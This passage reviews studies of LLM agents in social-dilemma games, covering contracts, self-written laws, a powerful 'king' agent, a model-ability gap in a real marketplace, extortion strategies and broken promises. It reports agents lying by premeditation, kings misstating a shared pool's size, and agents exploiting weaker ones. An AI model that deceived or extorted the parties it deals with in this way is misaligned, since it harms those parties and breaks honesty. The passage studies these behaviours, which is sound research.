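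A contract can keep firms sharing even if it is not always enforced. In the delivery example, a firm that holds back owes 3. If it has to pay with probability p, it expects to keep 5 − 3p, which is no more than the 3 it earns by sharing if p is at least two thirds. If it owes 10 instead, a probability of 0.2 is enough, provided the firm has 10 to pay. An online marketplace that already handles its users' payments could enforce such contracts, but the users would have to trust it. Contracts also need something that the parties can transfer and both value, such as money.

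Repeated interaction is the obvious alternative to contracts when no one can enforce them. It requires only that the same agents keep meeting and remember what happened. After selection had removed the weaker models, agents scored almost as high on average with repetition as with contracts. A contract may therefore add little for two firms that expect to deal with each other for years, but it would matter more between strangers.

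A contract can also sustain full cooperation on very unequal terms. Suppose A's agent offers a contract under which B pays A 1.5 each week that both firms share space, and a firm that holds back while the other shares pays the sharing firm 4. Sharing is then the better choice for both, so A earns 4.5 a week and B earns 1.5. B still gains by signing if refusing would lead to mutual defection, which pays 1. The cooperation rate is 100% and the joint payoff is the highest possible, but the Gini coefficient is 0.25, compared with 0 if both firms shared without the weekly payment.

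A contract can change who receives the gains as well as whether there are any. Tewolde and colleagues cite work by Haupt and colleagues (2024) on contracts that rule out wasteful outcomes but can distribute the benefits unequally. Their own results may show the same problem. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in these games, though its score has a wide margin of error. Voting on proposals partly protects the weaker side, but only if that side has a better option than accepting.

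### Agents that write their own laws

In the studies so far, the experimenters decided what kind of rule the agents could have. In Rehm's version of the fishery, called GovSim-SelfGovern, the agents write the rules themselves. After each round of fishing, they discuss the situation, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. The software first tries each law on a copy of the game and summarises the effects. If a majority votes for the law, it takes effect and runs again in every later round. No outside enforcer has to interpret these laws, but they still depend on software that no agent can switch off.

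Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. If it catches less, it draws on its savings, and when those run out it starves and leaves the game. Rehm varied how much the lake could supply:

- Under abundance, the group can catch 50 units a round and needs 35.
- Under duress, the sustainable catch falls to 32.5 units. The early surplus is just enough to cover the later shortage if the group saves all of it.
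- Under fatal scarcity, the sustainable catch falls to 28 units, enough for four agents. Fishing alone cannot keep all five alive.

The main outcome was intact-community survival, meaning the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. A group that expelled members could still count as intact. Rehm ran 40 groups in each condition, five per model.

| Condition | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
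|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

When resources were abundant, groups that could make laws survived intact more often than groups that could not, by 22.5 percentage points. In 12 of the 40 matched pairs, only the group that could make laws survived intact, and in 3 pairs only the other group did. A difference this large would be unusual by chance (p = 0.035), but it is not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = 0.211). The benefit is plausible, but another experiment would need to confirm it.

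That advantage disappeared under fatal scarcity. A catch limit can stop agents from destroying a lake that would otherwise feed them all, but it can't feed everyone when there are too few fish. The group then has to find food elsewhere or have fewer members to feed, and Rehm tested changes that made each of these easier.

In one version, the village began with a treasury of 100 units, which agents could use only by passing a law to distribute it. If the lake stayed full, the group would be short by at most 7 units a round, so the treasury could cover the shortfall for all 12 rounds. Intact survival rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful groups. The treasury largely removed the need to choose whom to sacrifice, but most groups still failed despite having enough resources to save everyone.

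In another version, the agents reasoned at length before proposing laws and making decisions. Intact survival again reached 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups had expelled at least one member. The agents proposed more expulsions, were more likely to approve them, and passed nearly three times as many laws. Reasoning helped here, whereas several reasoning models were the free-riders in the public goods game with sanctions.

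Agents without extended reasoning often proposed the remedy, immediately expelling a named agent, but then rejected it. Across the three conditions, such laws made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed limits on catches. Voting was not the only obstacle, because when Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, intact survival under fatal scarcity still reached only 15%.

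The way the ballot presented a law strongly affected how agents voted. Rehm took one law from an earlier game and put slightly different versions of it to a vote. When the summary showed that a named agent would leave immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so that the summary showed no effects yet, 54.7% were. Two thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so they had not simply overlooked it. When the ballot also named the agent who would eventually have to leave, approval fell to 32.6%, and nearly all of the additional opposition came from agents voting on their own removal.

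## When are the gains shared unequally?

Earnings can be unequal even without one-sided defection, because agents in use often won't meet on equal terms. One may run on a better model than its partner, or control a resource that both depend on. The stronger agent sometimes takes the larger share of continuing gains, and sometimes destroys their source, leaving everyone with less, including itself. Secret agreements between some members of a group can also put the rest at a disadvantage.

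### The agent that moves last

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) built a simulation called SovSim to study a shared resource over which one agent has more power than the others. Four agents, all copies of the same model, draw on a common pool of 120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to 120, but the pool collapses for good if they leave less than 12. An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remains after everyone has taken.

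Suppose all four take 15. That leaves 60, so each earns 15/3 + 60/4 = 20, and the pool refills. Now suppose three players take 15 and the fourth, who moves last, takes the remaining 75. The fourth earns 25, the others earn 5 each, and the resource is gone.

The last mover gains only 5 by emptying the pool. Each unit it takes adds a third of a unit to its payoff but removes a quarter of a unit from every player's share of the remainder, including its own, so it gains a net twelfth of a unit while each of the others loses a quarter. It also gives up 20 in every later round. Emptying the pool in the first round would mean forgoing 220 to gain 5, so even a purely selfish player should wait until the last round.

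In the basic version of SovSim, all four agents choose at the same time and can take at most 30. In the other versions, three agents choose first, and a leader sees what they took before it decides. The table shows how much worse groups did with a leader than without one. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, and payoff equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

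| Leader | What it can do | Fall in survival rate, six main models | Fall in survival rate, all eleven models | Fall in payoff equality, all eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | Moves last, takes up to 30 | 53.3% | 34.5% | 4.3% |
| King | Moves last, takes as much as it likes | 76.7% | 72.7% | 14.6% |
| King with announcements | Also tells the others the size of the pool, truthfully or not | 86.7% | 87.3% | 28.6% |

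The averages don't show how much the models differed. As equals, ten of the eleven models kept the pool going in every run. With a king, only GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash always did, and seven models never did.

Some groups settled into a lasting but unequal arrangement. In five GPT-5 groups, the boss took about 30 a round and each worker about 9, which left just enough for the pool to refill, and all five groups lasted to the end. With those amounts, the boss earns about 26 a round and each worker about 19. Payoff equality can stay high in this game even when agents take very different amounts, because most of each player's payoff comes from the remainder, which everyone shares equally. Equality was 0.94 in these groups, although the boss took more than three times as much as a worker.

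Other leaders left themselves worse off along with their group. GPT-4o mini's agents earned about 258 each over the whole game when they had equal power. With a king, the pool collapsed in the first round, and all four agents together earned 42. Even if the king had received all 42, that would be about a sixth of what it could have earned as an equal. The most unequal result came from Grok 4.1, when the king could make announcements. Payoff equality was 0.25, which in a group of four means that the king earned everything and the others nothing, but the total was only 40, from a single round.

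Groups lasted much longer when the leader's take was limited. Among the six main models, they lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss, whose take was limited, and 4.5 with a king, whose take was not. Adding announcements of the pool's size had no detectable further effect on how long the pool lasted, though the kings misstated the size in 108 of 115 rounds. The announcements did make payoffs less equal and increase the king's share. Lying seems mainly to have moved payoffs to the king from the agents that received the false figures.

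Across the eleven models, the larger the share of the available pool a leader took, the sooner the pool collapsed. The correlation was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is partly arithmetic, since a leader that takes everything ends the game immediately. The correlation also doesn't show why some leaders took so much, but ignorance of the rules is an unlikely reason. In separate tests, all six main models chose a sustainable plan over immediate maximum extraction at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o mini identified a sustainable amount in every test question, but its groups collapsed within a round or two. Huynh and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in the disaster game.

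The word "king" might have prompted the models to play a role. Borah therefore repeated the game on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with neutral labels such as "Agent D" and got nearly the same results.

SovSim takes its rules from a 2011 laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker, in which human kings took 18.16 on average. As king, GPT-4o took a similar average of 17.40 in the first round, but Llama 3.3 70B took 60 and GPT-4o mini took 72.60. The models' behaviour looks worse than these figures alone suggest, because they had income from eleven more rounds to lose, while the people played only one round and had no future income to protect.

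Borah ran each model only five times per version, using a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. In several conditions all five runs were identical, so they are closer to one trial repeated than to five separate trials. When the setting allowed more variety, GPT-4o's groups with a king survived in 80% of runs instead of 100%. The agents could not talk, punish anyone or make rules, and their goals included no penalty for being ahead, unlike those of Hughes and colleagues' learners, which had a guilt term. The large falls therefore occurred in groups with a powerful member and no institution to restrain it except, at most, a cap.

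### The agent with the better model

An advantage in ability may be much harder to notice than a king's advantage, which is written into the rules for everyone to see. *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods and money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their AI agents then spent a week advertising, haggling and closing deals on the company's messaging system without consulting them.

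The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

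Agents running on Opus got better prices than those running on Haiku. For 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all four markets, after adjustment for the item and the other agent's model, Opus agents got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are noticeable, since the average price was $20.05 and half the items sold for $12 or less. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

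A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller, so it changes how they split the gains from a trade but not the total. Missed trades do reduce the total, because a deal that both sides would accept leaves both better off. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. So people with Haiku, the weaker agent, seem to have made fewer deals and got a smaller share of the gains from each.

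The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the trades Opus made for them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

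They could not make up the difference with instructions either. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions for buyers or sellers.

Project Deal was a small pilot with volunteers from a single company. Opus agents may also have found better opportunities, which would make them seem better at haggling than they were. Most importantly, it was a market of single bargains rather than a repeated game, so it did not test whether such gaps grow over time.

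Whether the gap compounds over repeated trades depends on what people do with their gains. Someone who sells one item a week and gets $2.68 less each time is about $139 behind after a year, which is steady growth. The gap would compound if the people who were ahead could use their gains to get a further advantage, for example by paying for a still better model. Repetition could also narrow the gap, since a person who keeps getting poor prices can change agents or avoid certain partners. But this helps only people who realise they are losing, and the fairness ratings suggest that many would not.

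### The agent that sets the terms

An agent can also secure a larger share than its partner without having more power or ability. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma let one player fix the relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes them as simple strategies that depend only on what happened in the previous round. Game theorists call them zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof, and those used to take a larger share are known as extortion.

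Take the delivery firms from the first section, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If A's agent uses extortion, the two firms' long-run average payoffs obey

A's payoff − 1 = χ × (B's payoff − 1)

The 1 is what each firm earns when neither shares lorry space, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. If χ is 3, A earns three units above 1 for every unit B earns above 1. If χ is 1, both firms earn the same, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that the strategy can then be viewed as tit-for-tat.

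A's agent can enforce a factor of 3 by basing its chance of sharing each week on what happened the week before. The chance starts at 100% if the agent shared last week and 0% if it did not. The agent then adds [(A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1)] / 26, using last week's payoffs.

| Last week | A's payoff | B's payoff | (A − 1) − 3 × (B − 1) | Chance that A shares this week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
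| Both shared | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only A shared | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only B shared | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Neither shared | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Over a very long game, the proportion of weeks in which A shares is the same whether the count begins with the first week or the second, so the adjustments from one week to the next average zero. Since each adjustment is a fixed fraction of the fourth column, that column also averages zero, which is the relation above. The argument doesn't depend on B's strategy, so B's agent can't change the relation by playing differently. The game has to be long because the relation holds only for averages.

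B can still choose how much there is to divide. If B's agent always shares, A's agent shares in 7 weeks out of 11 on average, so A earns 3.73 a week and B earns 1.91. If B's agent never shares, each earns 1. A loses more than B when B refuses, but B loses too, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff will give in. When B gives in, the Gini coefficient is 0.16 and the joint payoff is 5.64 a week. Extortion is hard to spot from totals alone because full cooperation would bring only slightly more, 6 a week.

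People also give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory games in which people played against computer programs that used either an extortionate strategy or a generous one of the same kind. When the games were long enough and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People who know they are playing a program may see no point in punishing it to change its behavior, though the experiment does not show whether they reasoned this way.

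Extortion does much worse when more successful strategies spread, because extortioners also meet one another. If two firms each try to earn three times as much above 1 as the other, both can succeed only if each earns exactly 1. An extortioner also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat, which keeps the two players' payoffs equal. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 with each other, so in a large population with enough of them, extortioners fall behind.

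Extortioners can spread among agents that cooperate unconditionally, but only up to a point. With the payoffs above, a rare extortioner earns 3.73 while the cooperators earn 3. As extortioners become more common, they meet each other more often and earn less. The two strategies earn the same when extortioners make up four ninths of the population, and above that share cooperators earn more.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) also found, more generally, that in reasonably large populations extortion can help cooperation get started but is not the long-run outcome of evolution. A cooperator earns 1.91 against this extortioner and 0 against a constant defector, so cooperators fare better once extortioners have displaced defectors. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) found that evolving populations spend a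 disproportionate amount of time near generous strategies.

Extortion can succeed in very small populations. When only two players compete, success depends on who earns more, and an extortioner never earns less than its partner. An operator that ranks a handful of agents against one another may therefore select for extortion, even though the same strategy would fail in a large market.

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* also considered two separate populations that adapt to each other, such as a host species and the organisms living inside it, and found that extortion benefits the population that evolves more slowly. When one player doesn't adjust, the other has to do all the adapting, as B's agent does when it learns that sharing on A's terms is better than not sharing at all.

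An extortioner with a factor above 1 must sometimes defect straight after mutual cooperation to get ahead of a willing partner. With the basic prompt, none of the five language models that Pal and colleagues questioned ever did so, so none adopted extortion without instruction. They might still be vulnerable to an agent programmed to extort them, because a forgiving strategy keeps returning to cooperation.

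### How much inequality can cooperation bear?

Inequality can determine whether players cooperate at all, because a player with very little to withdraw can do little to punish a partner that defects.

In one example, two players play a repeated public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. The organiser gives them a total of 100 each round, so if both contribute everything, each gets 80. If one stops contributing, the other also stops for the rest of the game.

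- With 50 each, a player who defects gets 90 once and 50 a round afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if the chance of another round is 0.25 or more.
- With 75 and 25, the richer player gets 95 by defecting and 75 a round afterwards. It needs a chance of at least 0.75.
- With 85 and 15, the richer player gets 80 from full cooperation and 85 from keeping its own money. It won't contribute everything, however long the game lasts.

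In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation in games of this type. Hilbe told the magazine Nautilus that the harm from too much inequality was their "most robust result".

But a moderate amount of inequality can help if players also differ in how much good their contributions do. In one example, Hauser and colleagues use endowments of 25 and 75 and multipliers of 1.9 and 1.3. The table shows what full cooperation would produce with these multipliers if the organiser divided the money in different ways. The last column gives the lowest chance of another round at which neither player would gain by defecting.

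| Money held by the more productive player | Money held by the less productive player | Each player's payoff | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 72.5 | Full cooperation cannot last |
| 50 | 50 | 80 | 0.37 |
| 75 | 25 | 87.5 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 10 | 92 | 0.69 |

In the first row, the player with 75 would get only 72.5 by cooperating, so it does better alone. If the richer player is also more productive, the total is higher and cooperation is easier to sustain than with equal shares. This matches the main findings of Hauser and colleagues that overall welfare is highest when the more productive members have more, and that cooperation quickly breaks down when the less productive members have more.

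The last row shows that inequality can go too far even then. The total is higher than in any other row, but the richer player has so little to lose that cooperation needs a long future. Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, found that the division that makes cooperation most resilient gives more to productive players, but is less unequal than the one that maximises the group's welfare. In the example, the chance needed is lowest when the more productive player holds about 69, while the total keeps rising until that player holds about 93. A designer who allocates computing time or budgets among agents would face the same choice if those agents contributed to a shared pot. Under the most productive allocation, cooperation may collapse if the agents expect to stop working together soon.

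Players who start out equal can also become unequal. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had agents running on 13 language models recommend songs from a list of 48. When agents chose independently, the Gini coefficient of the songs' popularity averaged 0.446. It rose to 0.794 when agents saw the songs ordered by popularity, along with how often earlier agents had recommended each one. The experiment measured attention to songs rather than agents' earnings and did not include sellers, but sellers that depend on agents' recommendations might see their incomes diverge in the same way.

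### Who would choose a more equal society?

If inequality makes cooperation fragile, an institution that reduces inequality might benefit the whole group. Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) explored this in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, using a simulated society of 20 members. In every round, each member has a fixed number of tokens to keep, give to others or use to attack others and steal their wealth. Keeping tokens protects a member's existing wealth, and giving them increases the recipient's wealth. A rich member's tokens have more effect than a poor member's.

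The members run an algorithm rather than a language model. It identifies communities from past exchanges, picks one to join and spends tokens to strengthen it. In earlier work, researchers tuned 100 versions of this algorithm to approximate how people play the game. Institutions are extra players that follow fixed rules to collect fees, punish attacks and return tokens to members.

Without institutions, societies that began with more inequality grew less over 30 rounds. Their members kept more tokens for themselves and attacked each other more often. This fits the simple example of the two contributors, although inequality sometimes helps there by concentrating wealth in the most productive members. Richards and colleagues excluded this benefit by giving all members the same ability to create wealth through trade. They acknowledge that this assumption may explain why their results differ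 from some economic theories.

They then gave the society a starting wealth distribution like Great Britain's, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59, and added a government designed to give wealth and equality about the same weight. It charged everyone the same rate and rewarded members according to merit. After 30 rounds, the Gini coefficient had fallen to about 0.20, and total wealth was 38% higher than without a government. When everybody began with the same wealth and no member was a dedicated thief, strong governments instead slowed growth and increased inequality, because the members already kept each other in check.

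Not everyone shared in the 38% gain. Fourteen of the 20 members could be better off under this government, but the richest six, who held over 76% of the wealth at the start, did worse and had the means to resist the government. Richards and colleagues therefore let members choose between two institutions or stay independent, in games of 80 rounds. One institution redistributed by merit, much like the earlier government. The other returned tokens in proportion to the fees members had paid, which left the distribution of wealth roughly unchanged.

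About 70% of poor members joined the merit-based institution, while 56% of rich members joined the proportional one. The merit-based institution had slightly more supporters overall, at 39% against 35%, but held only 3.8% of society's wealth, compared with 13.9% for the proportional institution. The proportional institution usually won when the two came into conflict.

Inequality still rose in these societies, but more slowly. The Gini coefficient went from 0.59 to 0.64 with the two institutions and to 0.72 without any. Growth was also about 43% higher with the institutions. Poor members gained the most relative to what they started with, because the institutions helped them find trading partners. They left only 14% of their tokens unspent, compared with 35% without institutions. Rich members also attacked others less often.

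In another pairing, one of the two institutions attacked anyone who had not joined it. It attracted 87% of members, who had learned that staying outside was dangerous. Once nearly everyone had joined, it had few outsiders left to rob, and the society ended up richer and less unequal than one with no institutions. This happened only when the predatory institution could grow strong before a rival did, because an established rival would defend its own members. Richards and colleagues present such outcomes as ideas to examine rather than predictions, because very different models can produce the same pattern.

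## Do agents keep their word when they will meet again?

The language models that fished a shared lake usually agreed on catch limits in conversation, but nothing forced them to keep to them. Such agreements are useful only if agents tend to do what they say they will. Game theory gives reasons to expect this in some games but not in others, even when messages aren't binding and don't directly affect payoffs.

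Free messages can carry information when the players want roughly the same outcome. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis on how language models deceive one another, credits this result to the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, who also showed that communication breaks down when interests diverge. Interests largely align in a game called the weakest link, where five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. If the other four choose 5, a player earns 5 by doing the same and only 4 by choosing 4. A player that announces 5 and expects the others to choose 5 can therefore expect to earn the most by keeping its word.

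Interests conflict in the diner's dilemma, a five-player version of the bill-splitting game from the section on adaptation. The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2, and the expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8. Each player earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. But a player who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, so they are 3.8 better off whatever the others order. At a single meal, as in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, players therefore have no incentive to keep a promise to order the cheap dish.

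Repeated meals can give diners a reason to keep a promise. If everyone responds to a broken promise as grim trigger would, by ordering expensive meals from then on, breaking it earns 6.8 once and 2 a round afterwards, while keeping it earns 3 a round. Keeping it is at least as good if the chance of another round is at least (6.8 − 3)/(6.8 − 2), or about 0.79. Everyone always ordering the expensive meal is also an equilibrium, so repetition doesn't guarantee honesty.

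### Plan, announcement and action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested what language models do in these two games and four others. Groups of five agents played 10 rounds, and each round worked like this:

1. Each agent writes a private plan, covering what it intends to do, what it will announce and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their actions one after another, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
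3. Each agent sees all the announcements and privately chooses an action.
4. The software reveals every action and payoff. Each agent gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short explanation, and sees these notes again when it plans the next round.

The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In 18 conditions, one for each model in each game, all five agents used the same model. In another 108, one or two agents used a different model from the rest. Each of the 126 conditions was played 20 times, for a total of about 126,000 decisions.

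The prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome and neither allowed nor forbade lying. They also didn't mention the number of rounds or that another round would follow. An agent could guess that it would meet the others again because it had to rate their trustworthiness. But the experiment doesn't test how agents respond to a known chance of another round.

Shi and colleagues use the agent's private plan to separate two kinds of broken commitment. An agent may plan to order the expensive option but announce the cheap one, then order as planned. Or it may plan and announce the cheap option, then change its mind after hearing the others. The premeditation rate is the share of broken commitments in which the announcement already differed from the plan. In a game about volunteering, for example, GPT-5.2 broke 292 of 1,000 commitments. Its announcement had differed from its plan in 13 of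 those cases, a premeditation rate of 4.5%.

In games where agents choose a number, an action can match neither the plan nor the announcement. Shi and colleagues write that they don't count such cases as premeditated, but their formula includes them, so the rates for those games may be too high.

### The same model, honest and dishonest

The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke in uniform groups, with the premeditation rate in brackets.

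| Game | What each agent decides | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7% (99.9%) | 98.4% (99.8%) | 26.7% (98.1%) |
| El Farol bar | Go out or stay home; going pays 10 if at most two go and −5 otherwise, staying pays 0 | 49.3% (32.3%) | 98.6% (100%) | 36.6% (73.8%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer and earn 0, or refuse and earn 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | 29.2% (4.5%) | 65.7% (87.0%) | 61.9% (44.4%) |
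| Tragedy of the commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish; everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% (54.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) | 53.8% (89.2%) |
| Public goods | Put 0 to 5 tokens into a pot that grows by half and is split equally | 25.5% (92.2%) | 87.6% (94.6%) | 19.8% (91.9%) |
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 5 | 15.3% (75.8%) | 25.0% (75.2%) | 0% |

No model was the most honest in every game. Claude kept every commitment in the weakest-link game but broke 61.9% of them in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama's share of broken commitments ranged from 10.2% in the fishing game to 98.6% in the bar game. A single honesty score for a model would therefore depend mostly on which games the tester chose.

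In the weakest-link game, Claude's agents all announced and chose the highest effort and earned the maximum of 5 each, as theory predicts when interests align. GPT-5.2's agents faced the same incentives and kept about 85% of their commitments, but they earned an average of only 0.62. Aligned interests therefore don't guarantee that a group will coordinate well.

Across all 18 uniform conditions, 79% of broken commitments were premeditated, meaning that the agent's plan already differed from its announcement. Premeditation was most common in the conditions where agents lied most. Without the three conditions in which agents broke more than 90% of their commitments, the share falls to 69%.

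On average, agents became more honest as they played. Across the 18 conditions, they broke 70% of their commitments in the first round, 50% in the second and 44% in the last. This average combines four different patterns, and the table gives an example of each.

| Pattern | Example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | GPT-5.2, diner's dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
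| Drops quickly | Claude, diner's dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| Declines gradually | Llama, weakest link | 72% | 52% | 12% | 10% |
| Rises | GPT-5.2, volunteer's dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

Only GPT-5.2 broke its commitments more often as a game went on, and only in the volunteer's dilemma. Shi suggests that the GPT-5.2 agents announced they would volunteer, saw that others had done the same, and concluded that their own help was unnecessary. This would explain why so few of these broken commitments were premeditated.

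The declines could mean that agents learned that lying didn't benefit them. Shi and colleagues note that the models may instead be following simple rules that the prompt triggers. They ran no comparison groups without memory, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When a broken promise does no harm

Llama's groups broke 98.4% of their commitments in the diner's dilemma but still earned an average payoff of 2.99, almost the maximum for a group, because they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2's groups broke nearly as many commitments by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they earned 2.00. Shi describes Llama's groups as doing the same, but Llama's payoff rules this out. A group's average payoff is 3 minus the share of expensive orders, so only about 1% of the orders in Llama's groups were expensive.

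Llama's agents got no obvious benefit from these announcements, since falsely announcing the expensive dish doesn't make the others any more likely to order the cheap one. The agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, close to the minimum, even though they cooperated almost perfectly.

Similar behaviour hurt the agents in the volunteer's dilemma. In the first round, 98% of Llama's agents announced that they would volunteer and then didn't. No agent in any of the 20 groups volunteered, so every agent lost 5. In the second round, the share that did this fell to 41%, and the average payoff rose to slightly above zero.

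Honesty and cooperation also did not change together in the public goods game. The average payoff in that game is 5 plus half the average contribution, so the average contribution can be calculated from the payoffs.

| Model | Commitments broken, first and last round | Average contribution (of 5 tokens), first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100%, then 8% | 0, then 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, then 5% | 0.2, then 0.1 |
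| Llama 4 Maverick | 89%, then 90% | 2.0, then 0.4 |

Claude's agents became more honest and more generous. GPT-5.2's agents became just as honest, but mostly by openly contributing nothing. The rate of broken commitments improved by nearly the same amount in both groups, so it doesn't capture this difference in generosity.

### One Llama agent among four others

In the mixed groups, one agent plays the diner's dilemma with four others whose habits differ from its own. The table gives average payoffs per round, first for the lone agent and then for each of the other four.

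| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent announces first | Lone agent announces last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 against 2.37 | 0.23 against 2.68 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 against 2.62 | −0.10 against 2.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 against 2.60 | 6.31 against 1.82 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 against 1.95 | 5.54 against 1.98 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 against 2.00 | 2.00 against 2.00 |
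| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 against 2.00 | 2.01 against 2.00 |

Llama does well with copies of itself and badly with the other two models. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. A Llama group that looked stable in testing would be easy to invade, since a single Claude agent earned about three times as much as the Llama agents around it. If an operator kept only the best earners, Llama's cooperative behavior would probably disappear.

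Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to how the models interpret announcements. In their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its order accordingly, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as non-binding. When the other four agents announce the cheap dish, Llama orders it too, but the others order the expensive one and Llama pays a fifth of the total bill.

This explanation can be checked against the payoffs. If every agent orders the expensive dish, each earns 2. If one agent switches to the cheap dish, its payoff falls by 3.8 and the payoff of each other agent rises by 1.2. In the groups where Llama announced first, the payoffs fit only if the other agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 agents and 52% with Claude agents.

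In those groups, the GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements. They always ordered the expensive dish, so they must have announced the cheap one 79% of the time, and Llama may well have believed some of these false promises. The Claude agents broke only 14%, so they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Llama still ordered the cheap dish in half the rounds, usually after the others had truthfully announced that they would order the expensive one. It did the same in its own groups, where the others also announced the expensive dish.

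Misplaced trust is therefore a more plausible explanation for Llama's losses to GPT-5.2 than for its larger losses to Claude, which look more like the result of a habit of ordering the cheap dish. That habit varied with the other players, since Llama ordered the cheap dish about 99% of the time when it played with copies of itself.

Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent's action matched what another agent had announced. Llama's actions matched GPT-5.2's announcements more often (52%) than GPT-5.2's actions matched Llama's (43%), as their explanation predicts. But Llama's actions matched Claude's announcements less often (55%) than Claude's matched Llama's (80%). Two agents can also match without either paying attention to the other. If Llama usually announces the expensive option and Claude always orders it, Claude appears to comply.

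As a lone agent, Llama did worse when it announced last, even though it had heard the others' announcements first. Shi and colleagues suggest that hearing more announcements gave it more to trust. But all agents hear every announcement before they act, so the order changes only what an agent knows when it makes its own announcement.

Shi and colleagues describe two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents as still exploited, but in their full results the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT-5.2 agents. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the evidence that Llama loses to GPT-5.2 comes only from groups with one Llama agent.

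### A gap that costs nobody anything

Shi and colleagues conclude that large gaps arise mainly in the diner's dilemma, where one agent's restraint directly benefits the others, and say the gaps in the bar game are below 0.40. Their detailed results contradict this, since a Claude agent that announced last among four Llama agents averaged 8.55 in the bar game, while the Llama agents averaged about 0.04.

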